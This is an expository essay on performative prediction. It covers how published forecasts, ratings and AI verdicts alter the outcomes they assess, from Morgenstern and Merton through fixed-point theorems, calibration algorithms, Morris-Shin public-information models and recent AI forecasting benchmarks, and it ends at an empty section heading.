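# How publicly announced AI verdicts change the events they assess

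## What it means for a published verdict to change its subject

A published forecast, rating or fact-check sometimes changes what it assesses, because people read it and act on it. Suppose a concert ends while an accident is blocking part of the main road, and a navigation service recommends a small country road as the fastest way home. If enough drivers take the advice, the country road fills up and is no longer the fastest. The forecast was right when the service issued it but became wrong because drivers followed it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) use this hypothetical but ordinary scenario in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* to explain performative prediction, the branch of machine learning that studies models whose predictions change the data later used to evaluate them. A warning of heavy traffic can also make itself wrong, by leading drivers to avoid the road.

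### The terms

A verdict is any judgment issued about an event, a person, a firm or a claim. A forecast is public if people who can affect the outcome know of it, and private if they do not. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew this distinction in 1954. The size of the audience matters little. A credit score that one loan officer reads is public in this sense if the officer sets the interest rate. A prediction of a comet's return can appear on every front page and still have no more influence than a private forecast, because no reader can change the comet's path.

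The response function, R, gives the outcome, or its probability, once forecast p is published. Suppose a road has an 80% chance of jamming on a Friday evening if drivers hear no forecast, and every ten percentage points in a published forecast keep away enough drivers to lower that chance by six points. Then R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If a service calculates the 80% figure and publishes it, the chance falls to 32%. Publishing 50% would instead make the chance 50%, so 50% is a fixed point, meaning a forecast equal to the outcome it brings about.

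The 80% forecast in this example is self-defeating because publishing it made it less true, whereas a self-fulfilling verdict becomes truer when published. Both complicate the usual test of a forecaster, calibration, which requires that events given a probability p happen a share p of the time. If the service published 80% on a hundred such Fridays, jams would form on about 32 of them. An auditor would conclude that the service badly overestimates the risk, although its private estimate was exactly right.

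A wrong prediction is harder to catch when acting on it makes it come true. Suppose a lender's model predicts that 30% of a group of applicants will default, when only 20% would at the ordinary interest rate. The lender charges them a higher rate, and the extra cost raises their default risk to 30%. The model now looks perfectly calibrated, and comparing its scores with the borrowers' defaults won't show that it overestimated their original risk.

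### What publication can change

Publishing a forecast can change whether the predicted event happens. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital model. One estimates how likely a patient is to be readmitted soon after discharge. A high score prompts staff to arrange follow-up care, which prevents the readmission. This forecast is self-defeating in a useful way. The other estimates the patient's risk of death. A high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and offer supportive care instead. If the patient then dies, the forecast has fulfilled itself, and the patient's record will not show whether treatment would have worked.

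A rating describes a standing condition, such as a borrower's ability to repay, and affects its subject by changing how other people treat them. Lending is a common example. Fybish and Susnjak call a high-risk score a self-fulfilling prophecy because the bank raises the interest rate, the applicant struggles with the payments, and default follows. Kehrenberg and colleagues start from the same rise in the interest rate but conclude that the model ends up underestimating the risk. Both descriptions are correct. The higher rate makes the label "risky" truer, but the score was accurate for a loan at the old rate and is now too low. A verdict can therefore help bring about the outcome it predicts and still understate how likely that outcome is. Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe customers who know that a model is scoring them and change their payment patterns to suit it, so the patterns the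 model learned from past borrowers no longer reliably predict what new ones will do.

A fact-check usually cannot change whether a claim is true. If a senator voted against a bill in March, no label under a post will change the vote. The label can change how many people believe the claim and how many share it, and the same is true of the fact-checks that AI systems now publish. A fact-checker's influence therefore usually doesn't affect its own accuracy record. Some claims are borderline, and a fact-check of one acts like a rating because it can change what it assesses. "This bank cannot pay its depositors" is a statement about the present, but if a trusted checker wrongly marked it true on Monday, it might well be true by Friday.

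### Morgenstern's case against forecasting

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann, made the first sustained argument that publication spoils prediction. He published it in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting") in 1928, when economists had high hopes for the new statistics. *From Austroliberalism to Anschluss* (Leonard, 2006) describes the work as a treatise on method that denied that economic prediction was possible at all. Morgenstern had worked on it during a stay at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service was forecasting business conditions from a set of curves.

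Morgenstern criticized those curves because, he argued, an economy is too complex to show regular patterns. His deeper objection would have applied to better curves too. He wrote that any widely accepted forecast "sets up reactions which doom it to failure." Friedman (2014) quotes this line in *Fortune Tellers*, along with Morgenstern's illustration, in which Sherlock Holmes is fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes plans to ride to Dover, Moriarty will go there to catch him, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, so Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought the problem gets worse with more than two people.

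Suppose an economist predicts a price, but traders react to the forecast and the price comes out different. The economist then publishes a corrected forecast that accounts for their reaction. Traders react to the correction too, and the price moves away again. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) identifies this endless regress as the original reason for believing that nobody could make a correct public prediction in the social sciences.

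Ludwig von Mises gave a simpler example in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* (1962). If people hear in May that a boom will last until a crash in December, they will try to sell before December, and the boom will end early.

It is hard to dispute that people react to forecasts, but Morgenstern's further claim, that no forecast can survive the reaction, does not follow. In his example, Holmes and Moriarty are enemies, and each wins by doing what the other did not expect. Traders and drivers pursue their own ends rather than trying to prove a forecaster wrong, so their reaction may be small or may stop short of refuting the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that under fairly mild conditions there is a fixed point, a forecast that remains correct after people react to it. Morgenstern also considered only reactions that push the outcome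 away from the forecast.

### Merton's bank

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton took up the other direction and named it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which tells the story of an invented bank, the Last National, in 1932. The bank is sound and can pay out much of its money quickly. One Wednesday its president notices two dozen factory workers queuing at the counters, although payday is not until Saturday. A rumour has gone round that the bank is insolvent. More depositors come for their savings, and by the end of the next day the withdrawals have made the bank insolvent.

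Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks a bank run into steps. One depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws. A second sees the withdrawal, is persuaded by it, and withdraws too. A third now sees two withdrawals. Each withdrawal is evidence for the next depositor, and this feedback lets a weak rumour bring down a strong bank. A verdict from a trusted source would not need this build-up to start a run, since it could reach all the depositors at once.

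Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes the belief come true. He was most troubled that the prophet then cites the outcome as proof of having been right all along, which he called a "reign of error". His main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. The excluded workers had few other jobs open to them, so they took the work that strikes had opened up, and the unionists saw this as confirming their opinion. As evidence for this reading, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had all but disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted Black workers.

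Biggs is stricter than Merton about what counts as a self-fulfilling prophecy. He requires that a different belief would have produced a different outcome, and he doubts that all of Merton's racial cases pass. White Americans might not have paid for equal schools even if they had come to think Black children equally intelligent, because the belief may only have excused a hostility that would have had the same effects without it. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misread the cause, supposing that their belief merely reflected the facts. This excludes conventions such as driving on the left, which everyone understands to rest on what everyone else does. It would also exclude a credit downgrade that raises a firm's borrowing costs when investors know why the costs rose. Only the first requirement matters for judging how far publication changed an outcome, though whether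 people misread the cause affects how long the error lasts.

Merton mentioned the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote but did not pursue it. He also held that predictions change their subjects only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

### Buck's question

By the 1960s philosophers of science were asking which predictions should count as "reflexive", their word for both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. Roger Buck's 1963 paper framed the debate, and Harel (2026) sets out Buck's argument in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. In Buck's example, an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. So many growers believe the forecast and switch their land to other uses that the glut never arrives, and the price may even rise a little.

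Buck set four conditions for calling such a prediction reflexive. First, it would have had a different truth value if it had been private rather than public, or public rather than private. Second, the people involved would not have held the beliefs that led them to act if that status had been different. Third, they believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it. Fourth, something about its circulation, or the effects of its circulation, was abnormal or at least unexpected.

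Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, welcomed the contrast between normal and disturbed conditions, which is useful to a scientist. The wheat economist's theory may have been sound even though the forecast failed, in which case the failure is a spurious disconfirmation. Similarly, the bank's collapse is a spurious confirmation of the prediction that it would fail. But the fourth condition doesn't fit a navigation service or a rating agency well, because they publish as a matter of course and everyone expects people to react. The first three conditions describe these cases well enough.

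Later philosophers loosened the definition. In 1973, George Romanos proposed that a prediction is reflexive whenever the way it is worded or circulated helps to make it true or false. Harel objects that this is too broad. For example, a scholar might predict how many papers will appear in a certain group of journals, find the total one short, and make up the number by publishing the prediction in one of them. On Romanos's definition, the prediction would have fulfilled itself even though nobody believed it or reacted to it. Matthew Kopec made a more useful change in 2011, when he allowed that a prediction can count as reflexive if circulating it merely alters the *probability* of the event. Forecasts are now so often given as percentages that a definition based only on truth and falsity would miss most of them.

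Harel also objects to Buck's first condition. No one can observe what would have happened if a published forecast had stayed private, so Harel prefers to compare earlier and later predictions from the same theory. If the theory predicted well until people began to believe it and badly afterwards, their reaction is a likely cause. But much else may change between the two dates. An experiment can sometimes avoid this problem. Biggs describes studies in which researchers picked pupils at random, told their teachers that these pupils had unusual promise, and compared them with the rest of the class at the end of the year. The researchers could not observe how any one pupil would have done if the teachers had been told otherwise, but they could measure the average difference between the groups.

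### Verdicts from AI systems

Morgenstern's detective, Merton's bank and Buck's wheat growers are invented examples, and none involves a machine. The traffic and lending examples involve models, but they are also illustrations. We therefore need evidence to determine whether AI verdicts change events differently from older ones. They might do so because of their speed and reach, and because one model answers a great many people.

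Speed matters because a verdict can change an event only while its outcome is still open. A system that replies within seconds can reach people while they are still choosing a road or deciding whether to sell. Reach matters only if the audience includes people who can affect the outcome and who act on what they read, so influence can't be inferred from the number of users alone.

The third reason is less familiar. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the older economic theory dealt with a single central forecast about the whole economy, whereas a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each individual, and people's combined reactions change the world. A widely used AI assistant resembles both, because it answers each person separately but its answers come from one source and may well agree. Drivers who all consult one model may end up on the same road, whereas drivers who ask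 different friends will spread over several. But a system that tracked how many drivers it was advising could reduce the problem by sending them different ways, which a single published forecast cannot do.

An AI prediction can make itself more likely to come true without persuading anyone. When a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a clip, the platform puts the clip where the visitor will see it, which makes the visitor more likely to watch. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner rightly count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the visitor never learns of the prediction. We can therefore learn little from recommendation systems about how people respond to a verdict they have read.

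The readers of a verdict may also include AI systems. Grünbaum disputed Merton's claim that only human affairs show these effects, and Buck defended it. Harel answers that the effect requires agents who can hold a belief and act on it, and that so far these have in practice been human, though a sufficiently advanced AI system could qualify. A program that sold wheat because of another program's forecast would be reacting as Buck's growers did, but without waiting for the next planting season.

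## When a published forecast can still come true

Morgenstern's regress stops at a fixed point, where the forecast needs no further correction. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) proved that a fixed point exists for a commodity's price under two conditions. Herbert Simon proved the same for election forecasts that year.

### The 1954 theorem

At least one forecast p satisfies R(p) = p if the outcome is bounded and the response function R is continuous. A vote share, for example, is bounded between 0 and 100%. Continuity means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

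For a single outcome between 0 and 1, the proof takes one line: R(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals zero for some p from 0 to 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a square that has the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a dashed diagonal where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal. For a dozen prices at once, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which gives the same conclusion in any number of dimensions.

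The proof holds even if people react strongly or don't want the forecast to succeed, and it applies equally to human and AI forecasters. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) reports that Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the hard part of social prediction is the private forecast. Someone who can predict what would happen without publication should, in principle, be able to allow for the effect of publication too.

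Critics have attacked the continuity condition. In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the physicist John Barrow objected that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete choices, such as whether to support a candidate. Strictly speaking, he was right. In a committee of five, each change of mind moves the result by 20 points, so R can jump across the diagonal, where the result equals the forecast, without touching it. But in an electorate of a million, one changed vote moves the result by only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. If voters change their minds one at a time as the forecast rises, some forecast will be right to within about that margin. Barrow's objection therefore matters in practice only when the group is small or when many people switch at the same forecast.

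Economists found a further difficulty when they moved from one market to a whole economy. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of general exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction rests on a very narrow class of data.

### An election forecast

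Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to back a winner (a bandwagon effect), so each point the forecast is above 50 adds 0.3 points to the candidate's share. For a published forecast of p percent, the response function is R(p) = 52 + 0.3(p − 50). The 0.3 is arbitrary, since how much real polls move votes is an empirical question.

A pollster who publishes the private estimate of 52 will see the candidate get 52.6. Setting the result, R(p), equal to the published forecast, p, gives the forecast that comes true, about 52.86. If voters instead rally to the underdog, each forecast point above 50 subtracts 0.3 points from the candidate's result. Publishing 52 then produces 51.4, and the forecast that comes true is about 51.54.

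Morgenstern's regress occurs here but is harmless. In the bandwagon case, a pollster who kept replacing the forecast with the result it would produce would move it from 52 to 52.6, then 52.78, then 52.83. Each correction is three tenths the size of the one before, so the forecasts converge on 52.86. In the underdog case, the corrections alternate in direction but shrink just as fast.

The corrections don't always shrink. Suppose drivers react so strongly that each extra point in a traffic forecast lowers the chance of a jam by 1.5 points, and that a published forecast of 50% is accurate. A service that starts at 60% and keeps changing its forecast to match the resulting chance of a jam will go to 35%, then 72.5%, then about 16%, and eventually swing between 100% and 0%. Morgenstern would have recognised this behaviour, yet a forecast of 50% would be accurate throughout. The theorem guarantees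 that an accurate forecast exists, but repeated correction may not find it.

A forecast can also be absurd and still come true. If the bandwagon effect added a full point to the candidate's share for each point in the forecast, the candidate would always finish two points above the forecast until the share reached its ceiling. Only a forecast of 100% could then come true, because the share can't rise any further.

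### Two accurate forecasts, or none

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast puts the chance of failure below 50%, and a 95% chance if the forecast is above 50%, because depositors then rush to withdraw. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would both be accurate. Over many such banks, both would pass a calibration test and have the same average squared error, 0.0475. Accuracy therefore gives the forecaster no reason to choose the 5% forecast, even though only 1 in 20 banks fail under it, compared with 19 in 20 under the 95% forecast.

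Palacio-Vera traces this to how people respond to each other. He calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect most others to do, as depositors do in a bank run, and "hermits" if they do the opposite, as drivers do when choosing between two roads. In a population of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, any of a range of forecasts would come true, because people adopt whatever behaviour they expect of the others. A correct public forecast can then be possible even when a correct private one isn't, since without an announcement the forecaster may be unable to tell what people will expect. But a public forecast can fail if people only partly believe it. Suppose a forecaster announces that seven eighths of a group will cooperate, but the announcement has only half its intended effect and seven sixteenths do. The public forecast is wrong, although a forecaster who knew how far people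 would believe it could have predicted the result privately.

A warning can have the opposite problem. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening if the forecast is below 50%, because nobody takes precautions, and a 10% chance if the forecast is 50% or higher, because everybody does. No forecast is accurate, because any forecast below 50% is too low and any other is too high. Even the best forecasts miss by about 40 percentage points.

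*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above one half, and otherwise do nothing. In this example, distancing always prevents the wave and inaction always allows it, so every forecast from 0 to 1 is wrong. The paper proposes forecasting what would happen under each policy instead, which changes the question the forecaster answers.

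The 1954 theorem doesn't apply to the bank or the warning because neither has a continuous R, but the bank has accurate forecasts anyway. The warning example has a jump because everyone has the same threshold. If households began taking precautions at different forecasts, spread evenly between 40% and 60%, the risk would fall gradually from 90% to 10% over that range, and a forecast of 50% would be right. A single decision-maker with a fixed rule is more likely to cause a jump than a varied public. Such rules are common. School counsellors, for example, often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a cutoff.

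### Randomised forecasts

A forecaster facing the warning can do better by varying the forecast. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to decide whether to publish 49% or 50%. People ignore the 49% forecasts, and the event happens nine times in ten. They act on the 50% forecasts, and it happens one time in ten. Overall, the event happens on half the days, and the average forecast is 49.5%. An auditor who rounds forecasts to the nearest ten points will find them almost perfectly calibrated, but one who checks the 49% and 50% forecasts separately will find both badly wrong.

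Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always do something like this, however abruptly people respond. The forecaster must pass a list of calibration tests. Each test gives every case a weight, which may depend on the forecast and on facts about the person or event. The forecaster passes if the weighted average of outcome minus forecast is close to zero. If every case has the same weight, the test checks only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. Other weights can single out older patients, say, or emphasise high forecasts.

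The forecaster can find suitable forecasts from data, without knowing R. One method Perdomo uses is K29, an algorithm that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. For each possible forecast, K29 adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to errors made at similar forecasts. A positive total means events have happened more often than predicted around that value. If the total at 1 is zero or positive, K29 publishes 1. If not, and the total at 0 is zero or negative, it publishes 0. Otherwise it publishes a value in between where the total is zero.

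In the warning case, the first forecast is 1 and the event probably doesn't happen, so the second forecast is 0, and then the event probably does happen. The errors from these two forecasts balance at 0.5, which becomes the third forecast. People still take precautions, so the event probably doesn't happen, and the fourth forecast is lower. Later forecasts cluster on either side of 0.5.

The intermediate value theorem guarantees that K29 can find a balancing point, just as it guaranteed a fixed point in 1954. But now the forecaster's running total of errors must be continuous, while R can be discontinuous at any point. After n rounds, Perdomo's final forecaster makes each forecast using a rule picked at random from the n past forecasting rules. Its guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

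The calibration tests that K29 can pass have to be continuous too, so they must treat 49% and 50% almost alike. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, explain why the tests must be relaxed in some such way. An opponent who reads each forecast before acting can make the event happen if the forecast is below 50% and prevent it otherwise. The forecaster's calibration error is then always at least 50 percentage points. Randomising the forecast guarantees ordinary calibration only if people act without knowing the number drawn, so it doesn't help when the forecast is published in advance.

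Foster and Hart therefore use a less strict test, smooth calibration, which pools nearby forecasts. In their example, a forecaster gives a 30.01% chance of rain on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and a 29.99% chance on another 100, of which 80 are rainy. Both forecasts are far off, but when they are pooled, it rains on 90 of 300 days, exactly 30%. A forecaster can guarantee smooth calibration against any opponent without randomising. Against the contrarian, alternating between 49.99% and 50.01% is enough. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) gives a simpler proof of the guarantee, using a broader notion called continuous calibration.

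These results only partly answer Morgenstern. A public forecaster can always look calibrated when someone pools similar forecasts, but this doesn't guarantee that each forecast is right. Someone deciding whether to take precautions today learns very little from a forecast of about 50% if the actual probability is 90% or 10% depending on the forecast's second decimal place.

### Calibrated but uninformative

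Perdomo gives an example in which calibration is a poor guide even though every forecast is nearly right. Suppose publishing a forecast p makes the outcome's probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. Every forecast is then off by one percentage point. But a forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a value just above it is right on average, because the first forecast is a point too low and the second a point too high. This mixture passes every continuous calibration test to within an arbitrarily small error.

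The mixture also has almost the worst squared error available. If the forecast is 0.5, the squared error is 0.25 whether or not the event happens. If a forecaster always announces 0, the event happens 1% of the time, and the average squared error is 0.01. Always announcing 1 makes the event happen 99% of the time and gives the same average error. In the terms of performative prediction, the mixture is stable but far from optimal. This distinction matters most for models retrained on outcomes they have influenced.

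The forecasts of 0 and 0.5 both miss the true probability by one percentage point, but 0 scores better because it makes the outcome easier to predict. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster in such settings must influence outcomes, not just match them. That follows if the goal is low error, but low error would be a poor reason to let the forecaster choose the outcome. If the event is a bank failure, announcing 0, which saves nearly every bank, has the same squared error as announcing 1, which ruins nearly every bank.

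Kehrenberg and colleagues note that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues had made a very similar point about an oracle-like AI, whose task is to report probabilities. It can usually find a fixed point, but its score there can be arbitrarily bad. To remedy this, they looked for a scoring method that favours the better fixed points.

### Learning how people respond

Palacio-Vera objects that the 1954 result requires too much of the forecaster, who must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. The accurate forecast depends on that level of belief, so an accurate forecast may exist without anyone ever finding it.

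Misjudging how much people believe a forecast can produce a larger error than ignoring their reaction to it. Suppose the pollster in the bandwagon example publishes 52.86, but voters are only half as responsive as expected, so that each forecast point adds 0.15. The candidate gets 52.43, and the forecast is off by 0.43 points. If the pollster had published the uncorrected 52, the candidate would have gotten 52.3, an error of 0.3 points.

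A forecaster who is unsure of R may also do best to publish a forecast that is wrong on average. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) models a forecaster whose forecasts guide a policymaker. If the forecaster knows exactly how the policymaker will react, the best forecast accounts for the reaction and is unbiased. If not, the forecaster faces a trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose the bandwagon effect in the election is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 points. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is about 52.64, although the candidate will then get 52.79 on average. Moving the forecast towards 50, where nobody reacts, makes the result depend less on the unknown effect.

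Repeated forecasting removes much of the need to know R in advance. K29 uses only past forecasts and outcomes. Foster and Hart add that if people respond in the same continuous way every time, a smoothly calibrated forecaster must eventually publish forecasts close to fixed points most of the time. So a forecaster can use trial and error to find the forecast that Grunberg and Modigliani proved to exist, even where simple correction would make the forecasts swing back and forth.

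The number of forecasts required is a serious limit. The simplest test is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. For that test, Perdomo's bound for K29 guarantees an error below five percentage points, with 95% confidence, after about 25,000 forecasts. That is the worst case, and far fewer are often enough. A service that forecasts traffic every hour would make 25,000 forecasts in under three years, but someone forecasting an election held every four years would need about 100,000 years.

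The public can do some of the learning instead. In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations after each error. If they assume that others will do tomorrow what they did today, everyone avoids yesterday's crowded road, and the traffic swings from one road to the other indefinitely. If they adjust their expectations only partway each time, the swings die down and the traffic settles at a level that doesn't depend on the forecast. A forecast of that level eventually comes true even if people only half believed it at first. This helps an economist forecasting where a market will settle, but is of little use to a service forecasting this Friday's traffic.

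Forecasters can also learn R from experience only at forecasts that someone has published. A forecaster who has always given the bank a 5% chance of failure has an excellent record but no evidence that a 95% forecast would have been just as accurate. Publishing the 95% forecast to find out would probably make the bank fail. Similarly, once K29 settles near one half in Perdomo's example, its record provides little evidence about what would happen if it announced 0.

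People's response to forecasts may change, because those who see a forecaster fail will trust the next forecast less. K29's guarantee for its own running record still holds, since it covers any sequence of outcomes, but the guarantee for Perdomo's final forecaster no longer applies, because it depends on people responding as they did during data collection.

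## Why a public verdict moves people more than a private one

The response function describes how an outcome changes when someone publishes a forecast, but not why people react. They may learn something about the world from the verdict. Because the verdict is public, each person also knows what the others have heard. Some contracts and rules require people to act on a verdict whether or not they believe it. People may also treat the verdict's source as an authority on what they themselves will do.

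Suppose an analyst tells one depositor in confidence that a bank is weak. The depositor learns something about the bank. If the analyst publishes the same opinion, every depositor also learns that the others have read it. A depositor who is sure the analyst is wrong may still withdraw their money because they fear the others will.

### Information, and how accurate AI forecasters are

A verdict can inform people only if its source knows something they don't, so the source's accuracy matters. On ordinary forecasting questions, AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The newest evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that sets a team of the ten best AI bots against a team of ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is far too small a difference to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer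 2026 Results*).

On a yes-or-no question, this score is 100 times the logarithm of the probability the professionals gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the bots gave it. A lead of 0.26 points means that if the bots gave the outcome 60%, the professionals gave it about 60.2%. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points, equivalent to about 73% against 60%. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

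ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) explains that answering 50% to every question earns a score of 50, and perfect foresight earns 100. A typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8, an ordinary person 62.8, and a general-purpose language model with no special tuning a little over 61. However, the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

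*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought that AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. This weakness matters for public forecasts because what will happen if a forecast is published is also a conditional question.

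Accuracy also varies by subject. A machine-learning model at the Czech National Bank forecast quarterly GDP with an average error of 0.22 percentage points, against 0.21 for the bank's economists, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026). In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to predict how much various changes would help or hurt a machine-learning system. Even the best model's predictions accounted for only about half the variation in the results.

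An accurate forecast may still tell its readers nothing new. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 human and AI forecasters with those prices. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they had seen, and none reliably did better after correcting for the number of tests. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the comparison, notes in *Not So Fast* that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

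Someone who already follows the market would learn almost nothing from such a forecast, but most people don't follow it and might learn a good deal. NBER's *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* explains that even investors make predictable mistakes. A machine-learning model trained on data from 1970 to 2005 forecast company earnings and stock returns for 2005 to 2023, using only information that investors could have had at the time, and avoided errors that they made. But these forecasts were private, and if investors had read and traded on them, returns might have been different.

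### Knowing what others have heard

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) calculates how much extra influence information has because everyone knows that everyone has seen it. In the paper's model, each person in a large population tries to choose a number that is close to both the truth and the numbers others choose. An investor pricing a share is in this position, because the share's value depends partly on the company's profits and partly on what other investors will pay.

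The strength of the wish to match others is r, which lies between 0 and 1. A person's best choice is (1 − r) times their estimate of the truth plus r times their estimate of the average choice. Each person sees two signals, a public one that everyone sees and a private one that only they see. ("Private" has a different meaning here than in "private forecast", since a private signal does affect what its owner does.) Each signal equals the truth plus an independent random error. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a smaller error means higher precision. The public signal has precision a and each private signal has precision b.

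Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of a/(a + b), and their private signal the rest. In Morris and Shin's model the weight on the public signal is instead

a / (a + b(1 − r)).

Suppose everyone gives the public signal a weight of w. Private errors cancel out across a large population, so the average choice is w times the public signal plus (1 − w) times the truth. To match that average, a person puts a weight of rw directly on the public signal and the remaining 1 − rw on their estimate of the truth, which gives the public signal a weight of a/(a + b). Since everyone is in the same position, the total weight on the public signal must equal w, and solving for w gives the formula. If the two signals are equally precise and r is 0.5, the weight is two thirds, compared with one half for someone who is only estimating the truth.

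Suppose a published report values a share at 40, but an investor's own equally precise research points to 60. The investor's best estimate is 50. Other investors have also read the report, and their own research should on average point to the true value, which this investor puts at 50. The investor therefore expects their estimates to average 45, halfway between 40 and 50. By the same reasoning, the investor expects others to put the average estimate at about 42.5, and each further step brings the figure closer to the published 40. With r at 0.5, the investor settles on about 46.7.

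Now suppose each investor had instead received a separate confidential valuation, equally precise but with an independent error. An investor with a valuation of 40 and research pointing to 60 would choose 50. The extra 3.3 points in the first case come entirely from publicity, and they appear even if no investor is gullible or irrational.

The effect reverses if people want to differ from one another. Morris and Shin show that people then rely more on their private information, and the weight on the public signal becomes a/(a + b(1 + ρ)), where a and b are the precision of the public and private signals and ρ is how strongly people want to differ. With equally precise signals and ρ at 0.5, that weight falls to 40%. Publicity should therefore make a verdict more influential among Palacio-Vera's "trackers", such as depositors in a bank run, and less influential among "hermits", such as drivers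 choosing between roads. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found the same pattern in a broader class of economies, where a wish to match others makes people more sensitive to public information and the economy more volatile.

### When publicity does harm

Everyone who relies on a public signal shares its error, while private errors cancel out across a population. Morris and Shin concluded that a more precise public signal can therefore leave people further from the truth, because it leads them to give less weight to their own better information. Some readers took this as a reason for central banks to publish less.

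Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied to them under the same main title, arguing that their own model mostly favours publication. A small increase in public precision does harm only if

a/b < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

When r is 0.5 or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the condition cannot hold. The right-hand side is largest when r is 0.75, at 0.5 × 0.25, or one eighth. Better public information can therefore do harm only if private information is more than eight times as precise as public information, and the ratio must be higher still for other values of r above 0.5.

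The average squared distance from the truth in this model is (a + b(1 − r)²)/(a + b(1 − r))². With r at 0.75, the worst case, and b at 1, it behaves as follows:

| Precision of the public signal (a) | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (no public signal) | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1 (as precise as private information) | 0.68 |

A public signal is worse than none if it is less than half as precise as people's own information. Svensson thought it very unlikely that a central bank would know so much less than a single private investor. An AI system is also very unlikely to fall below that threshold on questions where it forecasts as well as the best humans.

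In *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply published alongside Svensson's comment, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted his conclusions. They pointed out that when r is close to 1, a public signal must be nearly as precise as private information to be better than no public signal. They also questioned the assumption that errors in public and private information are independent, since a mistaken conventional wisdom may make both wrong in the same way.

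In one model, a central bank can publish either its best estimate or a cruder one. The best estimate shares a source of error with people's own information, and the cruder one doesn't. At one setting, the best estimate has half the error variance of the cruder one, but publishing it leaves people further from the truth. Their average squared error is 0.39, compared with 0.35 when the bank publishes the cruder estimate and 0.5 when it publishes neither.

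Central banks also act on the economy directly. James and Lawler (2007) added this to the model in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* and found that it considerably strengthens Morris and Shin's original case against disclosure. How much a publisher should disclose therefore depends on what else it can do, as well as on how accurate its information is.

### Contracts and rules

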